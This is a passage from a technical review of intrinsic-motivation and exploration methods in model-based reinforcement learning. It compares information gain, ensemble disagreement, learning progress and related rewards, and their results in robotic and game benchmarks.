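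IG(s′) = E[log p(θ | s′) − log p(θ)],

where the average is over the new belief. The agent does not know s′ in advance, so it also averages over the outcomes it expects. Computing this directly would mean updating the model for every imagined outcome. Bayes' rule avoids this, because it says that p(θ | s′) / p(θ) = p(s′ | θ) / p(s′). Substituting gives

EIG = E[log p(s′ | θ) − log p(s′)] = H[p(s′)] − E_θ H[p(s′ | θ)],

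where H is entropy and p(s′) is the prediction averaged over the agent's beliefs. The expected information gain is thus the total entropy of the next state minus the entropy that would remain, on average, if the agent knew the parameters. Both terms depend only on predictions, so the agent can compute them before it acts.

We can check this result on the untouched slot machine, where splitting the entropy gave 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. A win changes the flat belief over payout probabilities into one that rises in proportion to the probability, and the KL divergence between the two is also 0.28 bits. A loss gives the mirror image of that belief and the same divergence. For the old machine, after 10,000 plays, the expected information gain is about 0.00007 bits, although its total entropy is still one bit.

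In an ensemble of B networks, the agent's belief gives each network a weight of 1/B, and the formula becomes

EIG = H[(1/B) Σ p_b] − (1/B) Σ H[p_b],

where p_b is member b's predicted distribution. This is the definition of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much a set of distributions differ. It is zero when all members predict the same distribution, however noisy that distribution is. It cannot exceed log B, because the most an observation can reveal is which member is right. For five members, the limit is 1.61 nats (a nat is the unit of information when using natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits).

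Caron and colleagues prove that the information gain falls to zero as data accumulate, so an agent that adds it to a task reward eventually pursues only the task. The proof assumes that the agent's initial beliefs do not rule out the true dynamics, which may not hold for a network that cannot represent them. Prediction error is not guaranteed to fall to zero in a random environment.

### Computing it for Gaussian predictions

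The average of several Gaussians usually isn't a Gaussian, and its entropy has no exact formula. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2019), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, got around this for their agent, MAX, by replacing the usual entropy with the quadratic Rényi entropy, −ln ∫ p(x)² dx. Squaring an average of Gaussians produces products of pairs of Gaussians, and each product has an exact integral. The resulting score is the Jensen-Rényi divergence. For a single quantity, when all members predict the same variance v, their formula reduces to

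−ln[(1/B²) Σ_i Σ_j exp(−(μ_i − μ_j)² / 4v)].

Each term compares the gap between two members' means with the noise. If all the means are equal, every term is 1 and the score is zero. If the means are far apart relative to the noise, every term is close to 0 except the B terms that compare a member with itself, and the score approaches ln B, the same upper limit as before.

The plain disagreement bonus, the variance of the members' means, follows from a stronger simplification. Plan2Explore, the agent in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020), trains its ensemble on squared error, which amounts to assuming that every prediction has the same fixed variance. The second entropy in the formula is then a constant, so the agent only has to maximize the entropy of the averaged prediction. That entropy is largest when the means are far apart, so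 Sekar and colleagues use the variance of the means in its place. They note that where the true noise varies, the bonus still measures what the agent would learn about the average outcome. But it treats every observation as equally informative.

### Why noise still matters

Suppose the agent's belief about the average outcome is Gaussian with variance σ_e² (the epistemic part), and each outcome adds noise with a known variance σ_a² (the aleatoric part). The entropy of a Gaussian with variance v is ½ ln(2πe·v). The total variance is σ_e² + σ_a², and the variance that would remain if the agent knew the true average is σ_a², so the expected information gain is

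½ ln(σ_e² + σ_a²) − ½ ln σ_a² = ½ ln(1 + σ_e² / σ_a²).

The information gain depends on the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric variance, while the disagreement bonus depends only on epistemic variance. The table compares the gain and the bonus in two places with the same epistemic variance, and for options A and B from the earlier three-member example.

| | Epistemic variance = disagreement bonus | Noise variance | Information gain (nats) |
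|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet place | 1 | 0.1 | 1.20 |
| Noisy place | 1 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Option A | 0.007 | 9 | 0.0004 |
| Option B | 0.667 | 0.1 | 1.02 |

The disagreement bonus is the same for the quiet and noisy places, but one visit to the quiet place teaches the agent as much as 100 visits to the noisy one. After n visits, the agent's remaining variance is 1 / (1 + n/σ_a²), which is 1/11 after either one quiet visit or 100 noisy ones. An agent that explores by disagreement will not get stuck at the noisy TV forever, because disagreement about the average picture eventually shrinks, but it may spend far too long there first.

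Option B scores higher than option A on both measures, by a factor of 100 for disagreement and about 2,700 for information gain. The Jensen-Rényi divergence is 0.0004 for A and 0.99 for B, nearly the same as the values from the logarithmic formula.

*Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (2023) uses a reward of this logarithmic form and proves that it is closely related to plain disagreement when the noise is the same everywhere. The two rewards performed similarly in its experiments. The logarithmic version should do better where the noise varies, because it depends on the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) rewards its agent with an upper bound on the information gain and uses the learned dynamics model only to compute that reward.

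Dividing by the noise makes the score sensitive to errors in the noise estimate. If the predicted variance collapsed towards zero far from the data, as Chua and colleagues found it sometimes does, even a tiny disagreement would produce a huge estimated information gain. Shyam and colleagues worried that, in an environment without noise, the agent might waste effort on making the members' tiny predicted variances match. They therefore moved every predicted variance 90% of the way towards a fixed upper bound in all their continuous environments. If that bound were 10, the Jensen-Rényi score would rate option B only about 107 times higher than option A, almost the same ratio as plain disagreement gives. With this setting, MAX largely ignores differences in noise.

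### VIME: measuring the change in belief directly

*VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) computes information gain from the change in the agent's beliefs about the dynamics. Its dynamics model is a Bayesian neural network in which every weight has its own Gaussian distribution. After each transition, the agent computes how one training step on that transition would shift these Gaussians. The intrinsic reward is the KL divergence between the new and old distributions, which has a simple formula for independent Gaussians. A random outcome in a well-explored place barely shifts the weight distributions, because thousands of earlier outcomes already constrain them.

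VIME divides the reward by a running average of its recent median values, so the bonus stays about the same size even as the agent learns less and less. Houthooft and colleagues argue that once the agent has fully learned the model, the differences between transitions vanish, so the bonus is equal everywhere and doesn't favor any action.

The VIME paper tested its method on simulated control tasks that gave no reward until the agent succeeded: a car had to escape a valley, a pole had to swing upright, and the half-cheetah had to run more than five units forward. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never succeeded. Agents rewarded for prediction error also did poorly, while VIME reached the goal in most cases. The results show that information gain helps when rewards are rare. They give little evidence about how well VIME resists noise, because none of the tasks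 contained anything like a noisy TV.

VIME's main drawback is that it trains slowly, because, as *VASE* (2019) points out, every reward requires a forward and a backward pass through the Bayesian network. Using the negative log-probability of the observed outcome as the reward was faster but performed worse. VIME's reward also depends on the accuracy of the network's distribution over its weights. When *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) replaced VIME's approximation with a more accurate one and left the rest of the agent unchanged, exploration improved considerably on all three tasks. This supports using information gain as a reward, since a better estimate of it led to better exploration, but it also means that VIME's original results understate how well information gain can work.

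Caron and colleagues point out that an agent can compute any reward of this kind only after seeing the outcome, so it can return to places that surprised it but cannot plan a route to places that would. The agent can compute the entropy formula before seeing the outcome, so agents that plan their exploration use that formula or disagreement instead.

### Subtracting the predicted noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues kept prediction error and tried to remove the noise from it. Their agent has a single probabilistic network that predicts the next observation. The intrinsic reward is

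squared error − η × predicted variance,

averaged over all the numbers in the observation, where η is a weight set to 1 or 2. On average, the squared error is the noise variance plus the squared error of the predicted mean, so subtracting the noise leaves the part that more learning could remove. For options A and B, the average rewards would be about 0.007 and 0.667, the same as the disagreement, and the agent would need only one network to compute them.

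They tested this in grid mazes of four and six rooms. In the noisy version, one otherwise useless action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random values. Without the noise, agents rewarded for plain prediction error and agents with the corrected reward explored about equally well. With the noise, agents rewarded for plain prediction error reached far fewer places, while those with the corrected reward reached almost as many as before.

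In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, the distracting action replaced the game screen with a random photograph. These experiments also included random network distillation (RND), in which one network learns to copy the output of another with fixed random weights, and the agent gets a reward wherever the copy is still poor. The corrected reward did better than both RND and inverse dynamics features with the distraction, but worse than both without it. New photographs can distract RND because they are new states, even though RND doesn't predict dynamics and so seems immune to random transitions. In Bank Heist, adding the correction made the agent cover more of the maze but score fewer points.

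The method depends on subtracting two large numbers accurately. If the network underestimated the noise of option A by 10%, the average reward for A would rise from 0.007 to 0.9, exceeding the reward for B. The reward for a single try of A would also vary widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 13 around an average of almost zero. In images, averaging over thousands of pixels removes much of this fluctuation, but it does not correct a systematic error in the variance.

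Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a clean separation of epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and that the predicted variance may be unreliable in unfamiliar states. An overestimate there would be especially harmful, since it would cancel the agent's curiosity reward for the states it most needs to visit. In the grid mazes, they set negative rewards to zero, which at least stops the agent from avoiding such states.

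### Learning progress

An agent can also avoid estimating noise altogether by asking whether its model is getting better. On random static, the model is as wrong after training as before, so there is no progress to reward. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, built this into a method called learning progress monitoring (LPM), which uses two networks:

1. The dynamics model predicts the next observation, and the agent records the logarithm of its squared error. The agent retrains the model at regular intervals.
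2. An error model learns to predict how large the log error was, for a given observation and action, before the latest round of training.
3. The intrinsic reward is the old error according to the error model minus the actual error of the current dynamics model.

If training reduces the squared error on a transition from 4 to 1, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. On static, where the squared error stays around 4, the reward is zero on average. Without the error model, the agent could compare only single errors, which are random.

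Hou and colleagues also prove that LPM's reward is at least a constant times the information gain, and that it is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They describe the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, but the lower bound does not guarantee that a higher reward means a higher gain. The proof also assumes the same Gaussian noise in every transition. A noisy TV violates that assumption because it adds randomness in one place and not in others, so the support for LPM in noisy environments comes from experiments rather than the proof.

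The clearest experiment uses a continuous-control version of the car in the valley. Hou and colleagues removed the task's usual rewards, placed three new ones at random locations, and measured how many of 100 regions of the state space each agent visited, as a share of the total. In the noisy version, an extra action freezes the car and returns a random observation. The table shows average coverage over five runs.

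| Reward | No noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 39% |
| Prediction error minus noise (Mavor-Parker and colleagues) | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60% |
| Prediction error on inverse dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 86% |

Noise reduced LPM's coverage the least, but disagreement explored more without noise. With noise, the six-point gap between them is small compared with LPM's variation between runs, about 15 points. The large drop for prediction error on inverse dynamics features is another case of the noisy-TV problem. Subtracting the noise did not fix prediction error here, and it gave the lowest coverage even without noise.

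In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, LPM explored the most when a wall showed random pixels (1,434 places on average) and when an idle action returned a random photograph (1,340). Without noise, a method that rewards distance from states visited earlier in the episode did slightly better. On Atari games, played with and without random photographs as a distraction, LPM scored highest in four of six comparisons, and the photographs reduced its Space Invaders score by only 4%. In a test with handwritten digits, its rewards for predictable and random transitions both settled near zero after about 150 training steps, compared with about 400 for the method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues. The evidence for LPM comes from the team that designed it, and in most tests the noise came from an action with no other use, which is the kind of distraction LPM handles best.

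Learning progress has weaknesses that these tests were not designed to reveal. Like VIME's reward, it can be computed only after the agent has acted, so a planner cannot use it to score imagined states. It may also be zero either because the model has learned everything or because it is stuck. A hard transition that takes thousands of examples to learn could look like random noise at first, and the agent might leave before its model starts to improve.

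### Penalizing noise as well as seeking information

The scores so far treat noise as something to ignore. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, penalize it. They start from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which organisms act to keep their long-run surprise low, measured by a quantity called expected free energy. Their reward is

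information gain − λ × expected entropy of the next state given the dynamics,

or equivalently the total entropy minus (1 + λ) times the noise entropy. With λ = 0 it is plain expected information gain. With a positive λ, the agent first explores, because the information gain dominates, and then settles on the most predictable actions once it has little left to learn.

They tested their agent, PRIME, on two small grid worlds. In one, the agent could catch randomly moving butterflies, and in the other it had to find the exit of a maze. They gave a task reward to only one agent, which served as a reference, and repeated each run with 15 random seeds.

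| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| Reward for familiar states | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |

PRIME did reasonably well in both worlds with a single setting. The agent rewarded for familiar states failed in the maze, and the one rewarded for disagreement did worse than random movement with the butterflies. But RND, a simpler method, came close to PRIME on butterflies and beat it in the maze. Furutanpey and Dustdar explain that the noise in both worlds is nearly uniform, and that prediction error and information gain agree under that condition. The test therefore could not show whether the free-energy reward has an advantage where noise varies.

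It also did not really test an ensemble estimate of information gain. PRIME's ensemble predicts future rewards instead of next states, and its members' predictions had converged so closely that their variance was about 10⁻⁷. The agent relied instead on a bonus that shrinks with the number of times it has tried an action in a given state. Such counts work in a small grid, but a robot with continuous joint angles almost never visits exactly the same state twice.

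The noise penalty makes the agent prefer predictable outcomes, whether or not they are useful. Once the agent had learned the slot machines, it would choose one that pays nine times out of ten (0.47 bits of entropy) over one that pays half the time (1 bit), but it would prefer a machine that never pays to either.

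## How do agents plan exploration when there is no task?

An agent without a task can use its dynamics model to imagine where different actions would lead, then follow the path along which the model is most uncertain. It can later use the same model to solve tasks it wasn't given during exploration. In simulations, agents that plan this way usually explore faster than agents that go back to whatever surprised them. However, planning agents can also spend time on things that are uncertain but useless, and some recent agents try to correct this.

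### Going back to surprises or planning for them

*An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (Bucher, Schmeckpeper et al., 2020) divides curiosity methods into those that score an action after the agent takes it, such as VIME, and those that score it beforehand, such as MAX.

Suppose an agent in a corridor opens a door for the first time and earns a high novelty reward, which trains its policy to return to the door. After a few more visits, the model predicts the door well and the reward is gone, but the agent keeps going back until further training changes its policy. Shyam and colleagues call this over-commitment. A planning agent can give a path through the doorway a high score before ever taking it, because its ensemble of models is likely to disagree about what lies beyond.

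### A decision problem with uncertainty as its reward

MAX, the agent that Shyam and colleagues built around the divergence between ensemble members, turns exploration into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem inside the model:

1. The agent acts at random for a short time and trains an ensemble on the recorded transitions.
2. It sets up an internal problem with the same states and actions as the real environment. A randomly chosen ensemble member predicts each next state, and the reward for an action is the divergence between all the members' predictions.
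3. Starting from its current real state, it solves this problem with any standard planning or learning method.
4. It takes the resulting action in the real environment, records what happens, retrains the ensemble and returns to step 2.

In larger environments, the agent retrains the networks and relearns the policy every 25 steps instead of after every action. It learns each policy from scratch, so behavior from earlier policies doesn't carry over.

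Shyam and colleagues first tested MAX on a chain of 50 states. The agent starts near the left end, moves left or right at each step, and returns to the start after 59 steps. In about half the states the two actions are swapped, so always choosing "right" fails, and random moves almost never reach the far end. Two actions in each state give 100 transitions to try. MAX, with only three networks, tried all of them in about 15 episodes. Two agents that explored reactively had tried 40% after 60 episodes.

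One of those two agents got its novelty bonus from a perfect record of the transitions it had already made, so poor novelty detection cannot explain why it was slow. The comparison still favors MAX somewhat, because the other agents were also pursuing the chain's rewards, including a tiny one at the near end, while MAX only explored.

In a second version of the chain, the leftmost state became a trap where any action left the agent in place or moved it one step right with equal probability. MAX still explored the chain, but more slowly. The members had trained on only a few random outcomes, so they continued to disagree about the trap, although the divergence would be zero once they all predicted even odds. The trap was next to the start, and this disagreement outweighed the weaker uncertainty at the far end. Noise therefore slows even an agent that can distinguish it from its own ignorance,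 because learning the odds of a random event takes many tries.

Two larger tests used simulated robots with a little random noise in their dynamics. Shyam and colleagues compared MAX with three other curious agents. One planned ahead but used the variance between imagined trajectories, which mixes noise with missing knowledge. The other two were reactive and used either MAX's divergence score or the prediction error. In a U-shaped maze, a four-legged robot using MAX reached the far end within 40 episodes, while the reactive agents had gone about halfway. On the half-cheetah, the agents explored without a task and then used their models to learn running and flipping. Random exploration was enough for running, but flipping required directed exploration, and the two planning agents did best, with MAX ahead. The reactive agent with MAX's score did worse than both planners, and since it differed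 from MAX only in not planning, the gap between them shows the effect of planning.

After exploring the maze, no agent learned to plan a route through it using only its learned model, even with larger networks. Shyam and colleagues suggest that errors building up over long rollouts were one reason.

MAX also overvalues repeated visits, because it adds up the information expected at each step as if earlier steps in the same plan had taught the agent nothing. In the quiet place from the earlier comparison, where the epistemic variance is 1 and the noise variance 0.1, one visit yields 1.20 nats, so a plan with ten visits scores 12. Together, the ten visits would yield only ½ ln(1 + 10/0.1), or about 2.3 nats. In the chain, this error led the agent to plan loops between pairs of uncertain states instead of visiting many different ones. Replanning after every step reduces the effect of the error,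 because the agent carries out only the first action before recomputing the scores.

The robot experiments used 32 networks. Bucher and colleagues reran MAX in the maze with ensembles of different sizes and compared it with their own method, which needs only one prediction network. MAX did better than their method with 16 or more networks and much worse with small ensembles. They were concerned about computing demands because a network that predicts video can fill a whole graphics processor during training, so an ensemble would need one processor per network.

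Their alternative trains a second network, a discriminator, to tell real outcomes from predicted ones, and the planner chooses the actions whose predicted outcomes look least real. With this method, the gripper of a physical robot arm reached every corner of its workspace and grasped more objects than with random movement. The method may be vulnerable to noise. For the box that slides either 4 or 6 cm, a network that predicts the average would always output 5 cm. No real slide would be 5 cm, so the prediction would look fake to the discriminator however often the robot pushed the box.

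### A guarantee that exploration finishes

A planner that relies on its model's average prediction can miss whole regions, for example if the model wrongly predicts that a robot cannot get over a step. The agent OPAX, from *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, deals with this through optimism, which means acting as if uncertain options were as good as they plausibly could be. At each imagined step its planner chooses an action and also chooses the outcome, within the range that the model considers plausible:

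next state = μ + β σ η + noise.

Here μ is the predicted mean, σ is the epistemic standard deviation, and β sets the width of the plausible range. The planner picks η, a number between −1 and 1, separately for each quantity in the state. If the model predicts that a box will slide 5 cm, with σ = 0.5 and β = 2, the planner may assume any average distance from 4 to 6 cm. It picks the value that leads to the most informative plan.

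This makes a proof possible. If the true dynamics lie within the plausible range, the best imagined plan promises at least as much information as the best real one. When the real outcome falls short of the promise, the gap comes from steps where the range was wide, and those are the steps where the agent has just collected useful data. *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* shows that, for Gaussian-process models, the remaining epistemic variance after N episodes of T steps is at most on the order of

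β T^(3/2) √(γ/N),

where γ measures how much there is to learn and grows very slowly with N for common choices of Gaussian process. Leaving β and γ aside, four times as many episodes halve the bound, and doubling the length of an episode nearly triples it. With enough episodes, the uncertainty falls to zero everywhere the agent can reach within T steps. The paper describes this as the first such guarantee for a rich class of nonlinear systems.

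The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The dynamics must be smooth in the sense that the chosen Gaussian process requires, and the noise must be Gaussian and equally strong everywhere. The paper relaxes the Gaussian noise assumption, but the bound then grows exponentially with T. For other models, including neural networks, it proves only that the information left to gain shrinks if the model's total uncertainty grows more slowly than the number of episodes, and it calls bounding that total an open problem. Like MAX, it also computes the information gain of each step separately and adds the results. The proof still holds because this sum is never smaller than the true information gain, so if the sum goes to zero, the true gain does too.

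Optimism added little in the experiments, which gave agents the same reward and changed only the planner. One planner was optimistic, one used the average prediction, and one switched randomly among ensemble members, as in PETS. All three explored much better than random actions, which never solved a version of the car-in-the-valley task. The optimistic planner was among the best on every task, though usually by a small margin. An agent trained on one task with a similar optimistic planner matched OPAX on that task but did much worse on tasks it had not trained for. That result supports exploring without a task when the later tasks are unknown.

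### Exploring from images

MAX and OPAX plan over physical states such as joint angles. A robot that sees only camera images needs a different kind of model. A latent world model compresses each image into a short list of learned features and predicts how these change, so the agent can imagine thousands of futures without drawing a single picture. Plan2Explore, the agent of Sekar and colleagues, explores inside such a model. After a few random episodes it repeats these steps:

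1. It trains the world model on all the images and actions it has recorded.
2. It trains five small networks on the same data. Each takes the world model's current state and an action, and predicts the features of the next image.
3. It trains an exploration policy on imagined rollouts, with the variance between the five predictions as the reward. A second network estimates how much reward will follow after the end of a rollout.
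4. It runs this policy in the real environment for an episode and adds the result to the record.

The five networks add little computation because they share one world model, which takes most of the compute. This largely avoids the computational burden that Bucher and colleagues worried about, although the networks' disagreement then depends on features that all five share.

When a task arrives, someone supplies its reward function. The agent labels its recorded experience with rewards, learns to predict them from the model's states, and trains a new policy entirely in imagination. Sekar and colleagues call this zero-shot learning if the agent collects no further experience, and few-shot learning if it may practice briefly. They used 20 standard tasks with simulated bodies, such as balancing a pole, hopping and walking, each with a maximum score of 1,000. They compared the agent with Dreamer,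 which uses the same kind of world model but received the task's reward throughout. The table gives averages over the eight tasks that have results for every agent.

| Agent | Zero-shot, after 3.5 million steps | Few-shot, after 1 million steps and 150,000 with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | 637 | 644 |
| Prediction error | 442 | 538 |
| Disagreement, one step ahead | 227 | 259 |
| Random actions | 218 | 155 |
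| MAX, adapted to images | 172 | 210 |
| Dreamer, with the task reward throughout | 702 | 700 |

In the zero-shot test, Plan2Explore averaged 564 over all 20 tasks, compared with 489 for an agent that explored using prediction error and 695 for Dreamer, which knew the task from the start. Among the agents trained without task rewards, Plan2Explore scored highest on ten tasks, the prediction-error agent on six, and an agent taking random actions on four. Each result comes from only three runs with different random seeds, so small differences on individual tasks mean little.

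The agent in the third row of the table, which Sekar and colleagues call Retrospective Disagreement, tests the effect of planning. It uses the same reward as Plan2Explore but can plan only one step beyond states it has already visited. It scored barely higher than an agent taking random actions in the zero-shot test, so disagreement appears to need a longer planning horizon to be useful.

The second row blurs the distinction between scores computed before and after acting. Prediction error is only available afterwards, but Sekar and colleagues trained a network to predict it so that the agent could plan with imagined values. That agent did about twice as well as the one that used disagreement and planned a single step ahead. Planning several steps ahead seems to matter at least as much as the choice of score. The poor result for MAX is harder to interpret because Sekar and colleagues had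 to adapt it from physical states to images.

In another test, task-free exploration generalized better than training for a single task. Dreamer collected data while learning to make a cheetah run forward, then had to make it run backward, flip forward and flip backward without new data. On these three tasks it did about as badly as an agent with random data, while Plan2Explore performed well on all four.

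### Exploring a world made of objects

A robot arm learns little about blocks while it moves through empty air, and an agent that begins with no knowledge of objects may take a long time to make contact with one. *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius, 2022) addresses this by building the existence of objects into the model. Its agent, CEE-US, receives the position and velocity of every object and uses an ensemble of five graph neural networks. Each network contains one function that computes how a pair of objects affect each other and another that computes how a single object moves as a result. It applies both functions to every object, so what it learns from pushing one block also applies to the others, whereas a plain network has to learn about each block separately.

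CEE-US explores by planning at every step, without training a policy. An improved version of the cross-entropy method proposes 128 action sequences of 30 steps, and each network in the ensemble predicts where they lead. The planner scores each sequence by the variance between the networks' predictions, summed over all state dimensions and steps. After three rounds of refinement, the robot takes the first action and plans again. Every 2,000 steps, which make up one training iteration, the networks are trained on all the data recorded so far. When there is a task, the planner uses the task's reward in place of the disagreement, without further training.

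The effect on curiosity was clearest in a flat playground where a ball could push four objects. Sancaktar and colleagues placed the ball at imaginary positions across the playground and mapped the disagreement at each one. Disagreement was concentrated around the objects after 25 iterations with graph networks, but only after more than 100 with plain networks. The plain networks initially had no data on collisions, so they all predicted that the ball could pass straight through an object, and the planner had no incentive to send it there.

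In a second environment, a robot arm played with four blocks. It began to move blocks repeatedly after eight iterations, lifted them after about 30 (about 40 minutes of robot time), and was often throwing and flipping them after 50. The version with plain networks did similar things much later. Three agents that learned an exploration policy without planning, using ensemble disagreement, RND or prediction error as the reward, rarely touched a block in 300 iterations.

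To separate the effect of planning from that of the reward, Sancaktar and colleagues gave their planner the RND reward instead of disagreement. It still produced far more contact with the blocks than a policy learned with RND, so planning accounted for much of the gain. The reward also mattered. With RND, the agent with graph networks spent more time holding blocks in the air, because RND treats every new block position as novel even if the model can already predict it. Despite the extra lifting, it was no better at stacking or placing blocks, and it was worse at flipping and throwing them.

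After 300 iterations, CEE-US solved many tasks without further training. The table gives success rates with four blocks. For tasks that require a tower, the rate is the share of runs in which the robot finishes every tower. For the other tasks, it is the share of blocks that end up in the right place.

| Task | Graph networks (CEE-US) | Plain networks |
|---|---|---|
| Move each block to its target | 97% | 83% |
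| Flip the blocks | 88% | 25% |
| Throw the blocks to distant targets | 61% | 32% |
| Build two towers of two | 24% | 1% |
| Build one tower of four | 2% | 0% |

The robot could also handle more blocks than it had explored with, flipping six with 83% success. Its success at stacking fell quickly with height, from 91% for two blocks to 27% for three. Sancaktar and colleagues point out that the length of the planning horizon limits how complex a behavior the robot can discover or carry out. The stacking reward also included a term that drew the gripper towards the next block, so the robot did not have to work out the order by itself. All results are averages over three runs. OPAX later matched CEE-US at moving, throwing and flipping blocks in this environment, also over three runs.

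Sancaktar and colleagues also trained new policies on each agent's recorded data alone, without a model. The policy trained on data from CEE-US picked up and placed one block in 43% of attempts, compared with 18% for data from the plain-network version and about 7% for data from the agents that didn't plan.

### When new things are not useful

CEE-US worked partly because its designers specified what counts as an object. Agents that see only images don't have this information, and Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) argue in *SENSEI* that novelty alone is a poor guide for them. A robot at a desk could keep finding novelty by hitting the tabletop at different speeds and never open the drawer. When they ran Plan2Explore on a simulated desk with a drawer, buttons and blocks, the robot mostly stretched its arm.

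Their agent, SENSEI, adds a judgment of what people would find interesting. It first explores with Plan2Explore to collect images. GPT-4, a model that handles both text and images, then looks at pairs of these images and picks the more interesting one, and a small network learns from its choices to give any image a score. During the main exploration, the world model also learns to predict this score, so the agent can rate situations it has only imagined. Its reward is

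interestingness + β × disagreement,

where β is small in dull situations and larger once the interestingness passes a threshold. The agent thus heads first for an interesting situation, such as standing next to a key, and then tries uncertain actions there.

In two dungeon games, over ten runs each, SENSEI picked up keys, opened doors and finished the game more often than Plan2Explore, although neither agent had a task. A world model from SENSEI's exploration also let a new agent learn to win faster, while one from Plan2Explore's exploration gave no consistent advantage over starting from scratch. On the desk, SENSEI touched most objects more often than Plan2Explore or RND, but over only three runs. GPT-4 did about as well with its own description of the desk as with a human's.

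The experiments also show why SENSEI still needs disagreement. An agent rewarded only for interestingness carried the key to a chest and then stayed beside it, because holding a key next to a chest was highly interesting and opening the chest would have ended the game. Only the reward for uncertainty gave the agent a reason to try opening it.

SENSEI's weakness is that its preferences come from GPT-4's ratings of a limited set of images. Sancaktar and colleagues found that it partly reinforces the tendencies in its first round of images. The ratings also get worse when the arm blocks the camera's view, so they gave GPT-4 a second camera angle. It is also unclear how much of Plan2Explore's trouble comes from its reward. In preliminary tests on the same desk, CEE-US was given the objects' positions and velocities and rewarded only for disagreement. Its model was good enough to open the drawer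 in 97% of attempts and the sliding cabinet in 87%. Plan2Explore's problem may therefore lie as much in what its model can represent as in its pursuit of uncertainty.

### Driving and robot vision

*InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) trained a car in a driving simulator with the Plan2Explore reward and a newer version of Dreamer's world model. The car explored one town for 500,000 steps with no reward for driving well. All training then stopped, and the exploration policy itself drove fixed routes in that town and an unfamiliar one. This is a stricter test than Sekar and colleagues' zero-shot test, which gives the agent a reward function to train on. In a second test, the car practiced each of two tasks for 10,000 steps with a reward. The table shows the share of drives without a crash or any other violation, averaged over four routes.

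| Reward during exploration | No practice, familiar town | No practice, new town | Lane following after practice, new town | Collision avoidance after practice, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 75.7% | 73.2% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| RND | 68.6% | 55.8% | 95.0% | 88.8% |
| Prediction error on inverse dynamics features | 62.6% | 48.6% | 79.6% | 85.0% |
| None; trained on the task for 510,000 steps | – | – | 89.0% | 88.4% |

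Disagreement lost the least performance in the new town without practice there and was best at avoiding collisions, while RND was slightly better at lane following. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

The simulation's rules may partly explain why a car rewarded only for uncertainty drove well. An episode ended whenever the car crashed, left the road or crossed a lane marking. Disagreement is never negative, so the car could collect more reward by driving carefully and staying on the road longer. In Khanzada and Kwon's formulas, the two rival rewards are centered on their running averages, which makes them negative about as often as positive and weakens the incentive to stay on the road. Some of disagreement's lead may therefore come from this difference in scaling. The test was also simple, since the car saw images with every object already labeled by type, had no brake and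 received no directions to follow.

Exploration can aim to improve a robot's vision instead of its control. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) let simulated robot arms collect their own training images. Their system, DySCOVER, rewards the arm for images that its vision network reconstructs badly and for movements whose visual result its world model predicts badly. It trains a single world model, not an ensemble, and computes both rewards after the arm has moved, so it is a reactive method.

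After 10 million steps, Zarifis and colleagues measured how well each vision network reconstructed 3,000 images of the robot in random poses. Rewarding bad reconstruction alone gave 21% less error than random movement. Adding the world model's raw prediction error to the reward reduced the reconstruction error by a further 6.8%, or by 14.5% when the prediction error was adjusted. The adjusted version rewards only the amount by which the prediction error exceeds what a slowly updated network predicts for that situation. This was meant to stop the arm from making large, fast movements merely because they are always hard to predict.

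DySCOVER's rule is almost the reverse of the learning-progress reward of Hou and colleagues, which rewards the agent when its error is lower than before. DySCOVER would still reward random static whenever an error happened to exceed the expected level, so the reward for noise would shrink but would vanish only if that level were set high enough. Zarifis and colleagues did not include ensemble disagreement among the five strategies in their main comparison, so their results do not show whether planning towards uncertainty would have collected better images.

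## How do agents weigh exploration against a task reward?

In greedy planning, an agent picks the actions with the highest expected reward under its model's average prediction. This often works when rewards are frequent, but it can fail completely when rewards are rare or effort is penalized. The agent can instead let epistemic uncertainty influence its choice, either through optimism, as in OPAX, or through posterior sampling, which means picking one plausible model at random and acting as if it were true. In large problems, the most practical form of optimism is to add a weighted uncertainty bonus to the task reward, but the weight is hard to choose. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset should subtract the uncertainty instead, because it cannot collect new data to correct its mistakes.

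### Greedy planning, optimism and posterior sampling

Suppose an agent knows that an old slot machine pays half the time and believes that a new one pays with some probability between 0 and 0.9, with every value equally likely. The new machine's expected payout is 0.45, so a greedy agent never tries it. An optimistic agent assumes it pays 90% of the time and plays it until the highest plausible value falls below 0.5. A posterior-sampling agent draws a value between 0 and 0.9 and plays the new machine if the value exceeds 0.5, which happens 44% of the time at first. As evidence accumulates, the plausible range narrows and both agents explore less.

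*ReversedQ* (2026) divides exploration methods into those that use bonuses for optimism and those that use posterior sampling. Optimism also works without a model of the dynamics. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes model-free algorithms that add a bonus to keep the estimated value of each action above its true value.

PETS is greedy. Its TS∞ rollouts resemble posterior sampling, but the planner averages the rewards over all ensemble members before it chooses an action.

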